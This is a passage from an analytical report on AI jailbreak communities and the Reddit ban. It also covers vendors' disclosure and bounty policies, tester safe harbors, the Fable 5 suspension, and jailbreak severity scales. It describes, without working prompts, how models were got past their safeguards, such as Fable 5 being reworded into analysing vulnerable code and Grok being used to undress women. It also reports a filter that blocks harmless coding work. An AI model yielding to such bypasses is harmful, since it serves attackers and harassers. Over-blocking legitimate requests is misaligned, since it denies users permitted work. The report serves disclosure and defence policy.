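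Reddit's ban was sudden and visible, and it closed a place people were used to visiting. But members lost only a forum. They could still use the chatbots and discuss them elsewhere on Reddit, so most had less reason than Instagram's users to look for a replacement. The greater risk is that some of those who did look found something worse, as Instagram users did on Twitter. Someone who joins a private group to replace a fairly tame forum may meet people trading much more harmful material, with no volunteer moderators to remove it.

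### After the Reddit ban

PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, which no single company controls. The report appeared within hours of the ban and didn't name a server or give any figures. Some people probably did move, but there is no way to tell how many, or how long they stayed. Discord was already popular with jailbreakers, so a busy server there doesn't prove that Reddit users moved to it.

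In January 2026, while people were using Grok to undress women in photographs on X, the news site 404 Media reported on a Telegram group that shared ways around the safeguards of Grok and other AI tools. The group predated the Reddit ban of a few weeks earlier. According to Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, had been following it for a couple of years. Former Reddit users may have joined it, but the published accounts don't show that they did.

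The group shows that people who wanted the kind of images WIRED found on r/ChatGPTJailbreak already had somewhere else to go. The group's members mostly used jailbreaks to harass and bully women, and some of its images showed minors.

### What defenders lose

Maiberg predicted, based on the methods he saw on Telegram, that Grok's problem would get a lot worse. Researchers and AI companies can get similar warnings from public forums, often before a method appears anywhere more formal. Gasmi and colleagues argue that defenders who watch only formal collections of attacks won't see new ones until online communities have refined them.

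AI companies have published little about how closely they follow forums. A company that runs its own chatbot can find many jailbreaks in its logs, so it probably loses less from a ban than outside researchers do. The maker of an open-weight model may lose more, because it can't see what people type into copies running on their own computers.

Researchers can still follow a community that moves to chat services, but it takes more work. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues collected more than 34,000 messages from 52 Telegram channels connected with booters and used them to learn when seized sites had returned. Their attempts to do the same on Discord went badly because the channels were volatile and Discord often banned them quickly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that had moved to public websites, partly because following people into scattered private channels would have raised technical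 and ethical problems. A researcher would have to find and get into each group, and decide whether it was acceptable to record people who thought they were talking privately.

In November 2026, Discord was making servers with more than 1,000 members discoverable on the web, according to Girdwood (2026), in *Discord change will expose tabletop RPG chat to AI scraping*. This could make large jailbreak servers easier to find, for beginners as well as researchers. Servers can opt out, and those with the most to hide are probably the most likely to.

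Reddit could have quarantined r/ChatGPTJailbreak instead, which would have kept it readable. Reddit shows visitors to a quarantined community a warning and removes the community from its search results and front page. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) describes earlier research in which quarantines substantially reduced recruitment but changed existing members' behavior little. A quarantine might have kept many beginners away from r/ChatGPTJailbreak while leaving its methods where defenders could study them. Reddit would still have had to individually remove the requests to undress women.

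## Whether private reporting channels work for AI

A platform can more easily justify deleting a jailbreak post if the person who posted it had somewhere else to report the jailbreak. AI companies have adopted many of the software industry's reporting arrangements, but mostly for ordinary security bugs, and they often reject jailbreak reports.

### What companies say they accept

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, then searched bug-bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for a way to report a flaw.

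No reporting channel was found for 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 21 offered only an email address or similar contact. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a formal program that took reports without paying for them. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The companies that make the models did better than these averages. Only 8% of them had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. Companies selling data science and machine learning tools did worst, with 68% having no channel. Those products are often harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

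Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted particular kinds of AI flaw and how often they ruled them out.

| Kind of flaw | Times listed | Times accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model by questioning it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
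| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaking is a share of the 11 policies that list it, not of all 264 companies, so one company changing its position would move the figure by nine points. Most companies don't mention jailbreaks, but that doesn't always mean they would refuse reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed AI flaws even though its policy didn't mention them.

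Companies were most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resembled familiar security problems. Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's files can usually report it and may earn a reward, but the rules may exclude a report about getting the same chatbot to explain how to poison a reservoir.

The failures that reach the public are often of the second kind. In a database of AI incidents, Piao and colleagues found that discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the entries involving the companies they studied, and misinformation for another 15%. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overrepresents failures that make good news stories and underrepresents those that companies fixed quietly.

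The survey ended in August 2025, and companies were revising their policies quickly. At least twenty had changed their rules on AI in 2024 alone. But a year after the survey, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most leading developers still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

### Why companies turn jailbreaks away

Google gives two reasons in the rules that Piao and colleagues quote: a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Meta excludes some AI failures because people can't reproduce them consistently. GitHub accepts certain low risks to make its product easier to use.

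Google's point about the user's own session makes sense when somebody gets a chatbot to swear, but much less when the user wants help hurting another person, because the victim is outside the session. Meta's problem is real because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, but a company can set a minimum success rate. OpenAI already does this in its public safety bounty, where certain attacks on AI agents qualify if they work at least half the time.

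Because Google considers jailbreaks a long-term problem, it relies on reporting tools inside its products. If a full fix takes years, a 90-day deadline may be unrealistic, and paying for every variation of a known jailbreak would be wasteful. But Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a report of a new jailbreak could still help Google improve its filters.

The work of sorting through reports is a stronger reason for caution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI warned that it could be a significant burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A popular chatbot has millions of users, so a company that paid for any jailbreak would receive a great many reports of trivial ones. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to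 harm and that it can fix with specific steps.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also have a less public reason not to acknowledge reports, which is fear of lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its model's dangers could later help people sue it for negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report has less of a record. As evidence of this fear, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from AI, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

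### What the leading developers offer

The table compares five developers' arrangements for reporting jailbreaks. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) rely on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account.

| Developer | Reward | Conditions for the reward | Other ways to report a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $35,000 for biological threats | Accepted application, confidentiality agreement | Public form, email address, open program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
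| OpenAI | $50,000 for biological threats | Accepted application, confidentiality agreement | Separate form for problems with models |
| Google | None | | Feedback button and legal complaint form |
| Meta | None | | No specific channel |
| SpaceXAI | None | | Safety email address |

Both bounties are for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts applications at any time and gives participants free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's most advanced public model. OpenAI's biology bounty was previously tied to a particular model, but in July OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

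These sums are well below OpenAI's top reward for ordinary security bugs, which rose to $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Only exceptional findings earn that maximum, so the gap between typical payments may be smaller. Pay matters partly because, as Anthropic has argued, someone with no legitimate and well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it on a black market.

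Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers anyone a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer, which is an overstatement in Anthropic's case.

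A private reporting channel only works if researchers know about it and someone acts on their reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports under its security policy within three business days, but it isn't clear that this covers jailbreaks sent to the other address. The researcher who reported the Inception jailbreak to Anthropic said that later messages went unanswered. While developing the reporting tool FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that many people who study AI flaws didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

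The criticism is easier to support for the other three companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment and can't track the report. On the legal form, users are asked to explain why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google says that submitting the form doesn't guarantee action. Neither tool has a place to explain a method that works across hundreds of questions. Google's bounty for AI products does cover three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines, but Google sends reports of content-rule violations elsewhere, according to Longpre and colleagues.

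SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models to a safety address. Barton-Cooper sent the chemical-weapon jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. One unanswered email isn't enough to judge how the company handles other reports, and its staff may have read this one without replying. But the jailbreak was about as serious as any that someone could report.

Even testers with good connections have trouble. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. In its experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

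### Secrecy and grading

A finder who joins Anthropic's bounty may reveal that the program exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak they submit, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, which cover every prompt, answer, finding and message. As they describe the agreements, neither has an end date.

It is easy to justify keeping a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it. Some material should stay secret afterwards too, because a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would still work after the developer had blocked the prompt that produced them. But this doesn't justify hiding when the failure happened or how long the company took to respond. If someone broke the safeguards in March and the company didn't respond until June, for example, customers and legislators could use that information,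 and attackers would gain little from it.

The agreements also cause problems when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who has submitted such a jailbreak to Anthropic or OpenAI may then warn Google. A careful participant might not warn Google, which would leave its users exposed.

Anthropic places fewer restrictions on people who find conventional security bugs. In its disclosure policy, it supports their right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 has similar terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it at an agreed time, and tell other affected developers, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions.

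Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the program after the Fable 5 suspension. The timing fits their explanation, though Anthropic may also consider leaks about biological weapons more dangerous than leaks about cyberattacks. Either way, the program shows that a leading developer can accept reports of serious jailbreaks without demanding permanent silence.

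Some people refuse to sign such agreements. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would accept one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty, and one with relevant interests said that signing was "a lot to ask". Nobody has counted how many capable testers stay away. Those who do can still publish their findings on X, where the developer gets no advance notice.

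Grading is another source of mistrust. Anthropic decides how much to pay using an internal rubric and its own judgment of how much harmful information a jailbreak reveals. It has a good reason not to publish the test questions, which ask about biological weapons. But it also has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor, since a serious one is embarrassing and costs up to $35,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let finders appeal to someone independent, and to publish enough of their criteria for an expert to predict the grade.

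After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a published scale for the severity of cyberattack jailbreaks. A common scale would make it harder for one company to call a jailbreak trivial when another would treat it as an emergency, though a company could still grade itself leniently.

### Legal risks for testers

Someone who finds a jailbreak may hesitate to report it because doing so means admitting they broke the developer's terms, and the company could close their account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Losing an account can end a project because the researcher can no longer use the model.

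They reported that this uncertainty led some researchers to study milder attacks and others to share their findings only with close contacts. They also reported that people who knew someone at OpenAI seemed to have a better chance of getting into its research programs. They drew these observations from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, which are good evidence that the fear existed in that circle but don't show how common it was.

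Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise is harder to keep because a tester and a criminal may type the same prompt, and the company's monitoring can't distinguish them.

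One proposal is for companies to let trusted universities or nonprofits approve testers in advance, or else to give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Advance approval would work well for an academic team but would leave out most hobbyists, who tend to discover problems by accident. An appeal could cover them, but only after they had lost access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case for such protections to US policymakers, noting that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

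Many companies now have safe-harbor clauses. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the rest. But a clause in a security policy may not protect someone who jailbreaks a model. For example, Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports, yet its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, and its promise not to sue applies to research under that policy. Anthropic also decides alone whether a person acted in good faith.

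HackerOne (2026), the bug-bounty platform that hosts Anthropic's program, introduced a safe harbor for AI research in January. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and other tests of its behavior. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. HackerOne says it followed recommendations including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others.

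HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, a power that Anthropic's policy reserves for Anthropic. But companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs. Opting in doesn't expand the range of products or flaws that a program accepts, so a company could promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still decline to reward it.

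The main government protection in the United States is a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice, for instance, may not be doing security research as the department defines it. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

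Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten state measures on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* and found that none gave a safe harbor to people who use a leading model for authorized security research. None created an offense for researchers either. Four of the measures had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The review was mainly about using AI to test other systems, rather than jailbreaking the AI itself. Disclose.io worried that developers with a new legal duty to prevent cyberattacks would refuse more requests from legitimate testers.

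A company's promises cannot protect people from every risk of reporting. Possessing sexual images of children may be a crime even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced them. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start, does not accept it, and directs the person to the proper authorities.

### Attempts to build better channels

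In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the NCSC and the AI Security Institute set out principles for jailbreak reporting. They advised developers to define clearly what counts as success and to address known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more. They also recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number. They warned that having a reporting program doesn't automatically make a model safer.

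This is sensible advice for a company that has decided to run a program, but it doesn't oblige any company to start one. The two agencies did not settle how public such programs should be or how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used. OpenAI and Anthropic already had bounties when the guidance appeared. OpenAI has since made its biology program permanent, though there is no sign that the British advice was the reason.

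To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The forms had little in common. OpenAI's bug-bounty form had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

A person using FLARE-AI first answers a few questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it deliberately. They then give details suited to the case, with as few as six required answers. The tool suggests developers and coordinators to notify, and the person chooses which of them receive the report. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally, so it doesn't create one large collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

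The tool came out in July 2026, and several organizations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the tool's developers fixed confusing parts of the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether more people report flaws or whether AI developers repair them sooner.

FLARE-AI can send a report to CERT/CC, and that connection may matter more than the form because a developer can ignore a stranger's email more easily than CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. But CERT/CC doesn't take every case, and its warning about Inception apparently didn't produce a lasting fix at Anthropic.

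*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a way to distribute reports with less work for the finder. A coordinator would label each report by model and type of danger, and organizations would subscribe to the labels they cared about. Meta could receive every report about one of its Llama models, for instance, and a government agency every report about cyberattacks. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, whose users are hard to trace.

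Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks and defenses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether it has protected anyone. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, though private sharing would be hard for the researchers to see.

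Independent testers have started writing their own disclosure rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce tells developers about universal jailbreaks and other severe security flaws before publishing. It treats most other problems with a model's behavior separately, and it keeps its freedom to publish research that holds developers to account. The AI Evaluator Forum requires testers who follow its standard to have a disclosure policy. These policies help with professional testers, but professionals are already the least likely to post a working jailbreak prompt on Reddit.

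### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most ambitious proposal is an organization that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would check each finder's identity, test the jailbreak and grade it on a common scale. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from money contributed by developers, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models.

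In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel to settle disputes between people who report flaws and the companies that receive the reports, because a company can reject a valid report by saying that its model makes mistakes at an acceptable rate. Each developer would first publish what its model is for and what it should not do, and the panel would judge reports against that description.

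A clearinghouse would directly address the complaints about secrecy and self-grading. It could also save a developer from sorting thousands of weak reports, which would answer one of the better arguments against accepting reports. But nobody has built one, and FLARE-AI does only part of the job because it passes reports on without testing or grading them.

A clearinghouse would need better security than most nonprofits have, because its staff who test jailbreaks would hold working methods for getting weapons information from several models. If developers paid for the rewards, they could threaten to withdraw when the published figures embarrassed them. The clearinghouse would also have no way to make a company fix anything unless it was prepared to publish after a deadline or had some authority from a government.

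The identity checks would deter some people who find flaws. Most of the accounts in Shen and colleagues' collection posted a jailbreak only once, and many of those people were probably just amusing themselves. Someone who finds a serious flaw that way may not want to send a passport to an office in Washington. A simple anonymous form, with identity checks only for people who want to be paid, would deter fewer of them.

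## Whether a rule can separate harmful posts from protective ones

A forum that wants to remove only dangerous posts has to grade every jailbreak it receives, as a clearinghouse would, but usually with less information and no testing staff. Even experts find these judgments hard. In June 2026, people who had access to evidence about one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 disagreed about whether it was a national security threat or routine programming.

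### The Fable 5 suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anyone who got past all of those safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

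The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. Under US export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

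Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, read the research because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the models code with security flaws, some already public and some planted for the test. Fable 5 refused to examine the code when asked one way but agreed when asked another. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

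Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work and argued that blocking it would only make the model worse at defense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which sounds more alarming. The two accounts may describe the same kind of file, since one way to test a repair is to attempt the attack it should stop. A moderator who found such a file on a forum would also have trouble classifying it.

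Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone.

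Anthropic wanted its product back, so Moussouris's support matters. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter against the controls, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the research, so their letter is weak evidence about how serious the jailbreak was, though it is good evidence that defenders valued these models.

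### The government's reasons

Administration officials described a much worse failure, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. If the officials were right, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was irrelevant, because the next person to use the method could have asked for something that only Mythos can do. The results that Anthropic and Moussouris describe don't show that the workaround opened the model's full abilities, and the officials offered no public evidence that it did.

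Lutnick raised a different danger in the letter. Reuters, in the story Dawn carried, reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg also saw the letter but reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts could be accurate if Lutnick named a risk without giving evidence for it.

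Events before the jailbreak may also have influenced the decision. The news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

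Officials were also angry about how Anthropic responded. Sacks said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and got no details in the first call. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". The order therefore reflected how much officials trusted the company as well as what they thought the jailbreak could do.

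Shortly after Fable 5 launched, Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X as proof of having "liberated" the model. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The government's order followed Amazon's private report, so the suspension isn't evidence that Pliny's public posts were dangerous.

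### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic and the government negotiated for more than two weeks. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but gave no figure for how often it happens. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that attackers could carry on with foreign and open-weight models while defenders had to put up with having harmless requests blocked.

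The filter may not be why the government changed its mind. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government. In a second letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

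During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. The same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Any workable policy therefore has to tolerate some jailbreaks, so it is important to know which ones are serious.

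### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks that it was developing with other companies. The levels run from CJS-0, or informational, to CJS-4, or critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
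- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

The four scores add up to a level. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Graders can raise the final level, for instance when no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a simple database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

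Anthropic also uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in logging software that a huge number of programs relied on. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If someone did the same today, the model's output would be the same, but the jailbreak's severity level would be zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

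A forum that used this approach would have to revisit its decisions. A post containing that output might deserve removal one month and be useful teaching material a year later, but moderators rarely recheck removed posts to see which have become harmless.

Publicity can raise or lower the score. The capability gain falls when the information a model reveals becomes widely known. But a jailbreak method counts as more dangerous once it is public, because it then gets the full score for discoverability, while a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

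Anthropic has a lot at stake in its draft scale. It had just spent weeks arguing that other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, and any jailbreak for which that is true scores zero on the scale. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0. The criterion is still sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does little damage. But it lets each company cite its competitors' models in its defense. If several companies release models that are equally easy to misuse, a jailbreak of any one of them could score zero.

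Resilient Cyber similarly objects to companies owning the scale by which people judge their products, and would prefer that an independent body maintain it. The newsletter also warns against relying too heavily on a single score. Software companies have used a severity scale called CVSS for nearly two decades, but research found that using it alone to decide which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. A jailbreak score also leaves out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

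CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes another scale, on which the government would judge a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain it. On the last point, the paper distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt, which is the distinction a forum most needs.

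In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the bug-bounty program 0DIN bases 40% of a jailbreak's score on how many companies and models it affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for, and 30% on how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on every company's models therefore scores higher with 0DIN, but it can score lower on Anthropic's scale if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

None of these scales would be easy for a volunteer moderator to apply. Measuring capability gain means running the same request on several models and having an expert compare the answers. Moderators will usually have to go by a post's wording and subject, and both can be misleading.

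### When moderators remove the wrong posts

YouTube had this problem with videos about computer security. By 2019, its rules prohibited showing people how to bypass secure computer systems. That July, Kody Kinzie, who made videos for a channel that taught security, said YouTube had penalized the channel for teaching hacking. The penalty kept the channel from uploading a new video about setting off fireworks over Wi-Fi. After security researchers complained, YouTube said it had made a mistake and restored the material it had removed.

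The error was easy to make, because a lesson on protecting a network may show how someone would break into it. YouTube later narrowed the rule, which by 2025 covered demonstrations of how to use computers with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data or cause serious harm. YouTube also makes exceptions for educational material. This protects teachers better than the old wording did, but moderators now have to judge intent, and a criminal can easily add "for educational purposes only" to the title.

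Nobody seems to have published an error rate for moderating posts about jailbreaks, or for security material in general. Figures for all kinds of content suggest mistakes are common. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten of its removals may have been errors. When YouTube relied more on automated moderation in the spring of 2020, it reversed about half of the removals that people appealed, up from about a quarter in the previous three months. People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the share of all removals that were wrong was probably lower.

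When harmful posts are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can remove more harmless posts than harmful ones. Consider a hypothetical forum with 10,000 posts about jailbreaks, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would remove 95 dangerous posts and 495 harmless ones, so about 84% of its removals would be mistakes. It is much better to have moderators check each flagged post before removing it, provided they can tell dangerous posts from harmless ones. They would then have 590 posts to read instead of 10,000.

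AI companies' own filters make the same kind of mistake. While researching an article about jailbreaks, Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for the latest research on the subject. The request triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 answered instead. The author could see what had happened, but someone whose post a forum deletes may get neither an explanation nor a substitute.

### What the law prohibits

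American speech law is mostly about what the government may punish, and it generally leaves platforms free to remove lawful posts. Still, courts and legal scholars have spent decades considering when instructions become criminal. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2005) named the subject in his article *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, by which he meant speech that makes a crime easier to commit, whether or not the speaker wants that. Such speech can include chemistry textbooks, detective novels and reports of security flaws.

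Most of this material also has lawful uses, and its publisher can't choose who reads it. Volokh doubted that the speaker's intent was a good test for material published to everyone. Intent is hard to prove, and instructions are equally useful to a criminal whatever their author intended.

He proposed that the government should be able to punish such speech when the speaker gives the information to particular people knowing they are likely to use it for crime, or when the information has almost no lawful use. He would also allow punishment when the information could help cause extraordinary harm, as instructions for nuclear or biological weapons could.

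By these standards, sending a jailbreak privately to someone who has said he plans to empty his aunt's bank account could be punishable. Publishing the same jailbreak probably wouldn't be, since people can also use it to test models. A jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon might fall into the last group, though its author could argue that the prompt itself doesn't contain the instructions.

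*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* shows how much intent can still matter in court. In 1993, James Perry murdered three people in Maryland, following advice from *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. For that stage of the case, Paladin had conceded that it intended to help would-be criminals and knew they would use the book. Paladin settled in 1999. Few people who post jailbreaks would concede this, so the ruling probably applies to very few of them.

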